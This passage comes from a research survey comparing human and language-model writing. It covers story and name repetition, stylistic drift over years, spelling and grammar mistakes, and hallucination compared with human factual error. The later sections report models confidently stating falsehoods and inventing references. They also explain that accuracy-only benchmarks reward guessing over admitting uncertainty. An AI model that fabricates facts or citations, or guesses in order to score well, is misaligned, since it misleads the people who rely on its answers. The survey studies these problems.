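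These are all differences in averages, so they aren't evidence of uniformity. Russell and colleagues measured spread separately, as the average distance of a story's features from the average for its source. This distance was 33.2 for people and 27.4 for the models, a difference of about a fifth.

They also measured each story's rarity as its distance from the 25 most similar stories in the collection. For 57.8% of prompts, the human story was the rarest of the six, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. This measure favors human stories because they make up only one-sixth of the collection. If they differ from model stories on average, they have fewer close neighbors even when they vary no more among themselves than model stories do. The distance from each source's own average avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence for uniformity.

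### Elias and the lighthouse

Models converge much further when the prompt gives no premise. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five versions of the request "Write a story" to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7B OLMo reasoning model, giving each version to each model 1,000 times. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

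"Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in 2,700 contemporary novels, compared with 2,428 in the model stories. Amateur stories from Reddit used the 11 words about as rarely as the novels did. The researchers didn't give people the same bare request they gave the models.

To find the source, Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's public training data. "Elias" was rare in the fiction used to train the base model (4.0 per million words) and more common in the stories used for later training (52.7), but still far below its rate in the model-written stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used for later training (3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the example responses to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage, reinforcement learning.

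So the models don't simply copy what is most common in their training data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models toward the "safest" stories, because many of the others involve copyrighted characters or adult content, but they didn't test this. The training data of the three commercial models is secret, so the search can't show where those models learned the same habit.

A lack of memory probably contributes to the repetition, because a model that handles each request separately has no record of having used "Elias" before. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested a way to provide such a record. Across 20 models, the chance that two randomly chosen characters from the same model's stories shared a first name was 7.3% on average. Banning the usual names mostly led the models to repeat other names instead.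 The researchers then had each model write a story with blanks for the names and propose five sets of names, while a program counted earlier choices and favored the less used ones. The chance of a shared name fell to 0.4%, though this method does nothing to vary the plots.

### Following authors over years

People's writing also changes as they get older, change jobs or take up new interests. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared this change with model text, using 6,086 documents by 412 people: 100 scientists, 195 Reddit users and 117 journalists. Each person had written for at least five consecutive years between 2012 and 2024.

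The researchers gave DeepSeek V1, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku the keywords, a one-sentence summary and the length of each human document, and asked for a text of the same kind. This gave each author a matching series of texts from each model. They represented every text as three lists of numbers, one for its vocabulary, one for its meaning (an embedding) and one for 20 features such as sentiment, sentence length and estimated personality traits.

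Averaging a writer's texts within each year gives one point per year, and total drift is the sum of the distances between successive points. For example, if the yearly averages are (0, 0), (3, 4) and (3, 5), the distances are 5 and 1, so the total drift is 6. The table shows the percentage of authors who drifted farther than the matching model series.

| Model | Vocabulary | Meaning | The 20 features |
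|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V1 | 32.8% | 83.0% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.1% | 85.2% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 74.8% | 97.3% |

Most people moved farther than the models in meaning and in the 20 features, while the models moved farther in vocabulary. Cao and colleagues write that people moved two to four times as far in meaning, but their tables don't confirm that ratio because they report only how often people moved farther.

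The result may be mostly another case of human texts varying more, rather than evidence that people's writing developed. Each scientist contributed one abstract a year, so drift for that group is the difference between one abstract and the next. Someone who alternates between two subjects would drift a long way without developing. If people were changing steadily and models only fluctuating, total drift divided by the distance from the first year to the last should be lower for people. In meaning, that ratio was about the same for both. Shuffling the order of each author's years and measuring again would help to show whether people's writing developed.

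The comparison is also uneven by design, because five years of experience can change what a person writes about and how, whereas these models stayed fixed and handled each request separately. It fairly tests whether the models' output can replace a real person's archive as training data, one of the uses Cao and colleagues have in mind, but not whether a model could imitate an author's development if given information about what had happened to that author.

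Cao and colleagues partly addressed this by matching topics, lengths and the number of texts per year. Because the topics came from the human writers, they introduced some of the human change into the models' writing, which still changed less in meaning. In another version, the researchers gave each model summaries of its own output from earlier years, at most 80 words per year. The human writing still changed more in meaning in 77% to 86% of cases.

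However, the prompt in that version included an instruction to "stay stylistically consistent" with the model's earlier texts, which discourages the change the study measures. The summaries also contained nothing about the human author's life or earlier writing. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that using full documents, or training on one author's texts, might give more human-like results.

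## Spelling and grammar mistakes

Language models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes unless the prompt asks for them. People are less consistent, and the same person may write a careful report in the morning and "runing late, sory" in the evening. The size of the difference depends on which people a study compares the model with and what it counts as a mistake.

### What counts as a mistake

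A surface mistake breaks a spelling, grammar or punctuation rule that the writer was trying to follow. Correcting it doesn't change the claims in the text.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a misspelling. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that linguists distinguish errors, which come from not knowing a rule, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. Both are surface mistakes in the sense above. Sociolinguists use the term "spelling variation" instead, because an unusual spelling can express a dialect or group membership.

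| Text | Surface mistake? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm gonna be late" in a message | No | The writer chose a familiar informal spelling |
| "on my way" in a chat, without a full stop | No | Chat messages don't need one |
| A learner's "She gave me a good advice" | Yes | The learner was aiming at standard English, where "advice" takes no "a" |
| "She don't know" from a dialect speaker | No | It follows the rules of the dialect |
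| "woooow" | No | The extra letters add emphasis |
| "The *Titanic* sank in 1913" | No | The form is correct but the year is wrong |

Whether something counts as a mistake can depend on the situation. A missing full stop is a mistake in a printed report, and "gonna" is a mistake if a learner believes it is the formal spelling. People who count mistakes can't observe what the writer intended, so every count is partly a guess. Model text has to be judged by the standard that the prompt and genre call for.

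Clean form and factual accuracy are also separate. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses published corrections to study articles that contain few grammatical errors but got facts wrong. (False statements are the subject of the next section.)

### How researchers count mistakes

The most careful way to count mistakes is to have people correct the text with as few changes as possible. Take the invented sentence "Yesterday he go to the library for borrow book". The smallest correction changes "go" to "went" and "for" to "to", and adds "a" before "book". That makes three mistakes in nine words, or about 33 per 100. Someone who rewrote the sentence as "He visited the library yesterday to borrow a book" would make more changes and inflate the count.

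*Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, 2026) describes two collections of writing whose mistakes have been classified. In one, annotators sorted the mistakes in 1,244 Cambridge exam scripts into 77 types. In the other, people made minimal corrections, and a program called ERRANT compared the original and corrected texts and classified each change.

Annotation is slow, so many studies use grammar checkers such as LanguageTool or Grammarly. Checkers miss mistakes that produce real words in a plausible order. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) lists a learner's phrase "spend many times on" among its LanguageTool examples, with the note "No errors detected".

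Checkers also flag correct text. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) examines reviews of machine-learning papers, where an ordinary spell checker raised too many false alarms over mathematical notation. The researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash count errors instead, but their prompt also has flaws. One of its examples gives "works" as the correction for "work" in "There are important work that exist", when the verbs need changing instead.

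### Learners, chat users and reviewers

The gap is widest for people writing in a second language. *Identifying ChatGPT-generated texts in EFL students’ writing* (Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura, 2024), an early comparison, used essays from 140 first-year students in Japan and 123 essays by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the students, 125 wrote on their own, 13 used ChatGPT to proofread their essays, and two had it write the whole essay. The ChatGPT essays had substantially fewer mistakes, but we can infer little from this about how the model compares with native speakers.

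*Imitating Mistakes in a Learning Companion AI Agent for Online Peer Learning* (2025) used Grammarly to count mistakes in texts by users and AI agents. The users' texts had an average of 6.34 mistakes, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary AI agent and 6.16 for an agent designed to imitate the users' mistakes.

The main evidence on chat messages comes from *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* by Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026). They took about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, summarized what each user wanted, and had models play the user in new conversations with the same goal. They used LanguageTool to count the errors in the user's messages.

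The study doesn't give the unit of its error rate, so the last column, calculated from the average number of words, shows what the figures would mean if they were errors per conversation.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Words per conversation | Reported error rate | Errors per 100 words, if the rate is per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.17 | 6.1 |
| UserLM (trained on real users' messages) | 90 | 10.77 | 12.0 |
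| GPT-5.2, told to be "a human user" | 659 | 9.91 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, given a more specific persona | 2,102 | 6.52 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to be "a human user" | 418 | 2.06 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, told to be "a human user" | 309 | 2.00 | 0.6 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 made far fewer errors than people, whether or not the figures are already adjusted for text length. GPT-5.2 came close to the human rate if they are adjusted, but made about a quarter as many errors per word as people if they aren't.

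Even if GPT-5.2 matched the human average, its errors didn't vary between conversations as much as human errors do, or varied more. Liu and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the error figures of one set of conversations would have to change to match those of the other. If a model made fewer errors across the board, this distance would equal the difference between the averages, as it does for GPT-4o mini, where both are 7.11. For GPT-5.2 as "a human user", the averages differ by only 0.74 but the distance is 4.02, so its errors were spread too evenly or too unevenly across conversations.

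The human error rate probably includes much that isn't a mistake. For example, LanguageTool normally flags sentences that start with a lower-case letter, though starting them this way is standard in chat. It may also wrongly flag names and technical terms in both human and model text. This could help explain why GPT-5.2's error rate had a correlation of 0.73 with the human rate across the study's 16 topics.

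The gap can only be small in professional writing, because people make few mistakes in it. In peer reviews checked with Gemini, the rate was 7.79 mistakes per 1,000 words in 2017 and 5.54 in 2024. In a 500-word review, a flawless model would therefore make only three or four fewer mistakes than a reviewer. These rates include only typos, misspellings and wrong plurals, so a full count would be higher.

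The share of reviews with no mistakes rose from 31.4% in 2023 to 37.8% in 2024. The researchers call these trends "very soft evidence" that reviewers were using language models, since better spell checkers could have the same effect. The error rate had also been falling for years before ChatGPT existed.

### Why people and models make different mistakes

People's mistakes have several causes, and *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) imitates them separately. A typing slip turns "the" into "teh". Someone who spells by ear may write "scencial" for "essential", as one learner did. A writer's first language can also cause mistakes. Japanese has no articles, so a Japanese speaker may write "I bought new computer". The study treats the informal spelling of users in a hurry as another category.

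A model writes by choosing tokens, so it doesn't hit the wrong key or spell by ear. It usually produces a common word such as "because" as a single token, while "becuase" takes several less likely ones. Most of its training text spells the word correctly, and the method used to choose tokens can make misspellings even rarer.

Suppose that 98% of the uses of some word in the training text are correct, and that ten misspellings share the other 2% equally. For simplicity, treat each spelling as one token. A base model that had learned these shares exactly would, at a temperature of 1, misspell the word 2% of the time, as people do. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling:

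- **Correct spelling:** 0.98² = 0.96
- **All ten misspellings together:** 10 × 0.002² = 0.00004

The misspellings now appear about once in 24,000 uses. A top-p of 0.9 would remove them completely, because the correct spelling alone has more than 90% of the probability.

A model trained on many people's writing rarely reproduces one person's habitual mistakes. Someone who believes "definitely" is spelled with an "a" will write "definately" every time, but the model almost never will, because that spelling is rare across all writers.

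### Telling a model to make mistakes

The GPT and Gemma figures from Liu and colleagues include some mistakes the models were prompted to make. The researchers told these models that people make typos and don't always punctuate perfectly, but not to overdo it. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2's reported error rate was about five times Gemma 3's, so an instruction to make "some" mistakes doesn't determine how many a model makes.

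A language model asked to write badly may still make no mistakes. For *DREsS* (2024), a collection of essays by learners of English, researchers had GPT-4o write essays that would earn given scores. Its sample essay for a score of 1 out of 5 had no grammatical errors, while a student's essay with the same score had grammatical errors and other kinds of problems.

Some prompts specify how often the model should make typing mistakes. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct play chatbot users with various habits. To imitate a careless typist, they told it to swap letters, drop letters and miss spaces in "roughly 1 in 5 words", and gave "can u fix ths" as an example. The table compares that rate with rates measured in human writing. The learner figure comes from *Investigating the Impact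 of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026).

| Writing | Mistakes per 100 words | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Careless typist requested by Suh and colleagues | 20 | Typos alone |
| Learners of English | typically 10 to 20 (per 100 tokens) | All types |
| Real chatbot users | 9.2 or about 6, depending on the unit | Everything LanguageTool flags |
| Peer reviews, 2017 to 2024 | 0.8 falling to 0.6 | Typos, misspellings and plurals |

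The requested rate for typos alone is as high as the top of the usual range for all learners' mistakes combined. It is two to three times the rate for chatbot users and more than 25 times the rate for reviewers. Some people make that many typos, and Suh and colleagues used this prompt for only some of their simulated users, but the rate is exaggerated for a typical person.

Readers seem to notice such excess. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), people judged sentences in seven languages with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, and found sentences with more typos less natural. At each rate, typos modeled on how people type seemed more natural than those from a simpler method.

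Matching a particular person is harder, because the model has to reproduce that person's mix of mistakes. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 learners of English, comparing the overall error rate and the types of error. GPT-5.4 prompted to play a given learner matched these less well than models trained on learners' own essays. Even after Nguyen trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on essays with marked errors, it generally made fewer errors per 100 words than the learners did.

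### Clean text as evidence

The absence of mistakes is weak evidence that a model wrote a text, because many people also produce clean text. Gemini found no mistakes in 31.4% of the peer reviews for the 2023 conference, which were written in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. If 100 of 1,000 reviews came from a model and all of these were clean, about 283 of the 900 human reviews would be clean as well, so only 26% of the clean reviews would be the model's.

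Even when a learner's essay has no mistakes, the learner may have written it and used a correction tool. In Mizumoto and colleagues' study, 13 of the 138 students who wrote their own essays (9.4%) had ChatGPT proofread them. Suppose that a model again wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, all of them clean, and that the only clean essays by students were those proofread this way. About 85 students' essays would then be clean, and a teacher who accused everyone with a clean essay of using a model to write it would be wrong 46% of the time.

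A text corrected by a language model can keep all of its author's wording. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (2025), researchers added typos to 15 customer-service emails and had GPT-3.5 Turbo correct them. The model did so reliably without changing the wording or the message. Shan and colleagues found that other editing requests do change vocabulary, so the result depends on what the person asks for.

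Grammar mistakes are not good evidence that a human wrote a text. In *Identifying Whether a Short Essay was written by a University Student*, Saarna (2024) had ChatGPT imitate the grammar mistakes of non-native writers. Experienced English teachers, 47 in total, correctly identified the source of 54.25% of the essays, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?*, Kurt, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn teachers against treating mistakes as a sign that a student wrote the text. In their test, three teachers told student texts from GPT-4o texts with 82% accuracy. Useful cues included personal experience, references to specific ideas and the use of pronouns. However, all three teachers had taught the course and knew what its students usually wrote.

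Expert readers can often tell human text from model text without relying on mistakes. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people who worked with language models, using texts in nine languages, including some by GPT-4o. They averaged 87.6% accuracy, mostly in tests where they saw a human text and a model text side by side. The main differences they described were that human texts had more concrete detail, cultural nuance and variety.

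## Hallucination compared with human factual error

When a language model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Many studies use it more broadly, for any statement that a document in the prompt doesn't support, even if the statement is true.

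### Checking against the world or against a source

Suppose that a model summarizes an article that wrongly dates the sinking of the *Titanic* to 1913.

| Sentence in the summary | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* sank in 1913. | Yes | No |
| The *Titanic* sank in 1912. | No | Yes |
| The *Titanic* sank in 1910. | No | No |

If an article gives a year as 1913 when the correct year is 1912, a researcher who checks a summary of it against the facts will count 1913 as a hallucination and accept 1912, while one who checks it against the article will accept 1913 and count 1912 as a hallucination.

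Unsupported statements can be invented details or reasons. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, describe a summary in which Qwen2.5 gave a patient's age as 45, although the hospital report didn't mention an age. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated patient record attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to "worsening control". According to the record, the dose rose because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

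A useful summary may draw conclusions that the source doesn't state. A clinician who reads about insulin and high blood sugar may write "diabetes" even if the word isn't in the record. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) criticizes strict matching against the source for ignoring this kind of medical reasoning. Some published hallucination rates for clinical notes therefore probably include sound inferences counted as errors.

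*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM in mid-2025 with questions about up to 300 documents on a proposed US ban of TikTok. One researcher checked the answers sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 12 of the 40 answers (30%). The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they presented a senator's opinion as fact or described an article's intended audience without any basis in the text.

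Earlier sections covered features that a program can count from the text alone, such as passives and distinct words. To identify hallucinations, someone has to check claims against the world or a source, and the people who do this often disagree. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), three annotators judged the same 200 chatbot dialogues. Their agreement was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

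### One citation, five explanations

Suppose an essay cites "Harmon and Voss (2017), *Sleep Loss and Spelling Accuracy in Adult Writers*", but nobody can find the article. The same citation could have come about in several ways.

| How the citation came about | What it is |
|---|---|
| A model, asked for real sources, produced it | Hallucination |
| A student who knew that it didn't exist added it to look well read | Lying |
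| A novelist put it in an imaginary professor's bibliography | Fiction |
| A student half remembered a real article by Harmon and got the co-author and title wrong | Misremembering |
| The article existed when the model's training ended, but the authors later withdrew it | Outdated knowledge |

The words alone can't distinguish lying from fiction, because lying depends on what the writer believed and intended, and fiction on what the reader can expect. But researchers can check whether a faulty citation refers to a real work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and the reference contains details that are provably made up; a missing author or journal name doesn't count.

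*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Every citation had more than one error. For example, one might combine familiar author names, a title that doesn't exist, and a working link to a different paper. Someone who mistypes a year leaves the rest of the reference intact, so a reader can still find the work.

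### Factual errors in newspapers

People also publish false statements without meaning to. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023 into 11 categories.

| Category | Corrections | Example (printed, then correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 57 | Washington State; Oregon State |
| Whole phrase | 30 | "imposed sanctions on Deloitte"; "criticized KPMG" |
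| Number with the right number of digits | 29 | 30 million yen; 35 million yen |
| Date | 24 | June 2020; June 2021 |
| Wrong character with the same sound | 23 | 本田; 本多 (both read "Honda") |
| Related word | 18 | sales; operating profit |
| Number with the wrong number of digits | 15 | 2 tons; 20,000 tons |
| Opposite word | 14 | youth employment; youth unemployment |
| Unit or period | 11 | per barrel; per gallon |
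| Other word | 9 | "proposed a budget"; "is expected to propose" |
| Grammar | 4 | "11th 1st"; "November 1st" |

Wrong characters are common because people typing Japanese enter the sound of a word and then choose among characters that share it. Wrong characters, wrong units and wrong numbers of digits together make up 49 of the 234 corrections (21%). The researchers then sorted 620 false answers that language models had given, taken from two existing collections, and found only one in these three categories. The models usually replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another, or a number with one of the same length.

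More than half of the model answers come from a collection whose makers told ChatGPT to write plausible falsehoods, and that instruction may have made this kind of substitution more common. The corrections also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and the newspaper admitted. The study supports the claim that people and models make different kinds of errors better than it supports any claim about which makes more.

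Models are not yet reliable at finding such errors from memory. In news articles with planted errors, 79% of the words that GPT-5.4 marked as wrong were wrong, but it found only 39% of the wrong words. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 52% on the planted errors and 16.9% on 147 real errors from the corrections. GPT-5.4 did relatively well on units and digits, where common sense can reveal an error such as a record human body weight of 635 grams. It had no web search in the test, so a model that could look facts up might do much better.

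### Doctors and models on the same task

Medicine has the most direct comparisons, because hospitals want to know whether a model can take over paperwork. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared 70 pairs of patient consent texts, one by a physician and one by a language model, without telling reviewers which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* did the same with 292 pairs from a Dutch hospital in April 2025, using a model built into the hospital's record system. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on outpatient appointments, using a tool that listens to the conversation to produce the AI notes.

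| Task | Measure | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent texts | Texts with a hallucination | 0% | 27.1% |
| Consent texts | Texts with an inaccuracy | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Consent texts | Texts with an omission | 20.0% | 8.6% |
| Discharge summaries | Correctness, out of 5 (median) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Discharge summaries | Trusted by both reviewers | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Appointment notes | Accuracy, out of 5 (mean) | 4.83 | 4.67 |
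| Appointment notes | Thoroughness, out of 5 (mean) | 3.94 | 4.56 |

In the consent texts, only the difference in hallucinations was statistically significant. None of the physicians' 70 texts contained a hallucination, but that doesn't rule out a low rate. If 4% of physicians' texts contained one, a sample of 70 would still have none about 6% of the time (0.96⁷⁰).

The two sets of Dutch summaries had the same median score for correctness, but a few very bad texts do not affect a median. The reviewers rejected nine of the model's summaries (3.1%) as untrustworthy and only partly trusted another 34.

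The studies' results on completeness differ. The model left out less in the consent texts and appointment notes, but its discharge summaries were less complete than the physicians' (a median of 4.5 against 5). A tool that records an appointment can draw on the whole conversation, whereas writing a discharge summary requires picking out what mattered from a long record, and the physicians had usually met the patient.

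Clinicians who rated the summaries of simulated patient records mentioned above noted 11 pieces of wrong information in the AI summaries, only one of which they labeled a hallucination, and 12 in the clinicians' summaries. When the writer is given the facts, models seem to make about as many plain errors as clinicians but are more likely to add something that has no basis. These results are for particular hospital systems, so they may not hold for the strongest current models.

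### Invented references

Compiling a reference list from memory is much harder for models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test by Walters and Wilder, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 had invented 18%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a later study in which GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40% to 50% of those references existed.

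None of these studies asked people to write references from memory. Few people would try, since scholars normally copy references from a database or from the work itself. It would be fairer to compare papers published before and after language models became common, though researchers may have checked or corrected the references a model gave them for recent papers.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, made this comparison with 111 million references from four collections of papers. They searched for each cited title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT, mostly because of formatting problems or works missing from the databases, but their share was stable until late 2022. They treat any later excess over that share as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in biology preprints,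 0.27% in medical and life-science journals, 0.39% on arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

This method can't show how often people invent references without a model, because any they made up before 2022 are part of the baseline, which the researchers subtract. The link to language models is indirect but fairly strong, since the excess was larger in papers and fields whose abstracts showed more signs of model use. Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references among many real ones, which suggests that their authors accepted some of a model's suggestions without checking them rather than having a model write everything.

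Such rare errors are hard to count. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a 17% rate of fabricated references in surveys of language-model research. When the researchers reread the reference lists of 50 surveys from their source files, the estimate fell to about 0.14%. The original figure came from faults in extracting and classifying the citations.

Hallucination rates also look higher when measured by paper than by reference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites an audit of three conferences on language technology, which found that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. A paper with one invented reference out of 40 counts fully toward that share, even though only 2.5% of its references are invented.

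### Rates for recent models

Hallucination rates from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 40.8% of 400 real dialogues from April to August 2023. Their definition was wide and included answers that don't address the question. Of the 800 individual answers, 31.4% contained a hallucination of some kind and 19.6% contained one that contradicted the facts.

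The independent tester Artificial Analysis tests how well language models recall difficult facts in business, law, health, software and other fields. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), dropped questions that had become too easy, and the best model still gained 54 more points for right answers than it lost for wrong ones.

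That test's "hallucination rate" is not the share of answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The other figures in the table follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
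|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers but rarely declined to answer, so it was wrong more than four times as often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A model could reach 0% by never answering, so the rate is only meaningful together with accuracy. No human results exist for this test, and because it uses hard questions, it doesn't show how often these models are wrong in an ordinary email or essay.

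Models also differ greatly when a question has no answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, with instructions to answer "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5 nano described a nonexistent microbe as if it were real in 0.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 2.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, in 92%.

### Facts that appear only once

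Language models almost never misspell a word, but they can invent a person's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to patterns in the training text. Spelling follows regularities that recur millions of times, but nothing about a person's name or job predicts their birthday, so a model that hasn't encountered the date can only guess.

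They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Take any model and use it as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Test this judge on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. If the judge can't tell them apart, the model must also produce false statements when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

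V is the set of valid answers and E the set of errors. An unknown birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V| / |E| is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary next-token training keeps it small. A judge with no information about a birthday is wrong half the time, so the formula gives an error rate close to 100% for that birthday.

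Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts a model will have to guess. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two little-known people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next mention will be of someone new is also 2/10. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

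That figure is approximate, because the full theorem also subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples, N, grows:

error rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

With a 20% share and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion examples, about 8% for a million, and zero for 10,000.

The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But a base model imitates its training text, including how rarely the writers admit that they don't know something.

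### Tests that reward guessing

Instruction tuning could teach a model to decline to answer more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It knows 60 of the answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average. If it declines to answer those 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong.

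| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 70 − 30 = 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 − 90 = −20 | 60 |

In general, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, where L is the penalty. Guessing pays only if p is above L / (1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

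In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the study, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Each share of wrong answers below is the published score with no penalty for wrong answers minus the published score with a penalty of 1.

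| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered accuracy for every model. A company that wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would therefore have a reason not to use it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the test question. When the rule was stated, models that used the check scored higher than models that didn't.

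### How much the account explains

The theory of rare facts doesn't easily explain why models often invent references. A published article is usually listed in many places, such as journal pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. Their theorem gives a minimum error rate, so it allows higher rates but doesn't predict them. Rarity still matters, however. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an earlier study found that models reproduce a reference more accurately the more often other works cite it.

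*Innovation* (2026) points out a conceptual weakness in the earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala on which this one builds. The earlier theory defines a "fact" as anything the source of the training text could contain, true or not. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The newer theory avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start, but it has to assume that the training text contains no errors.

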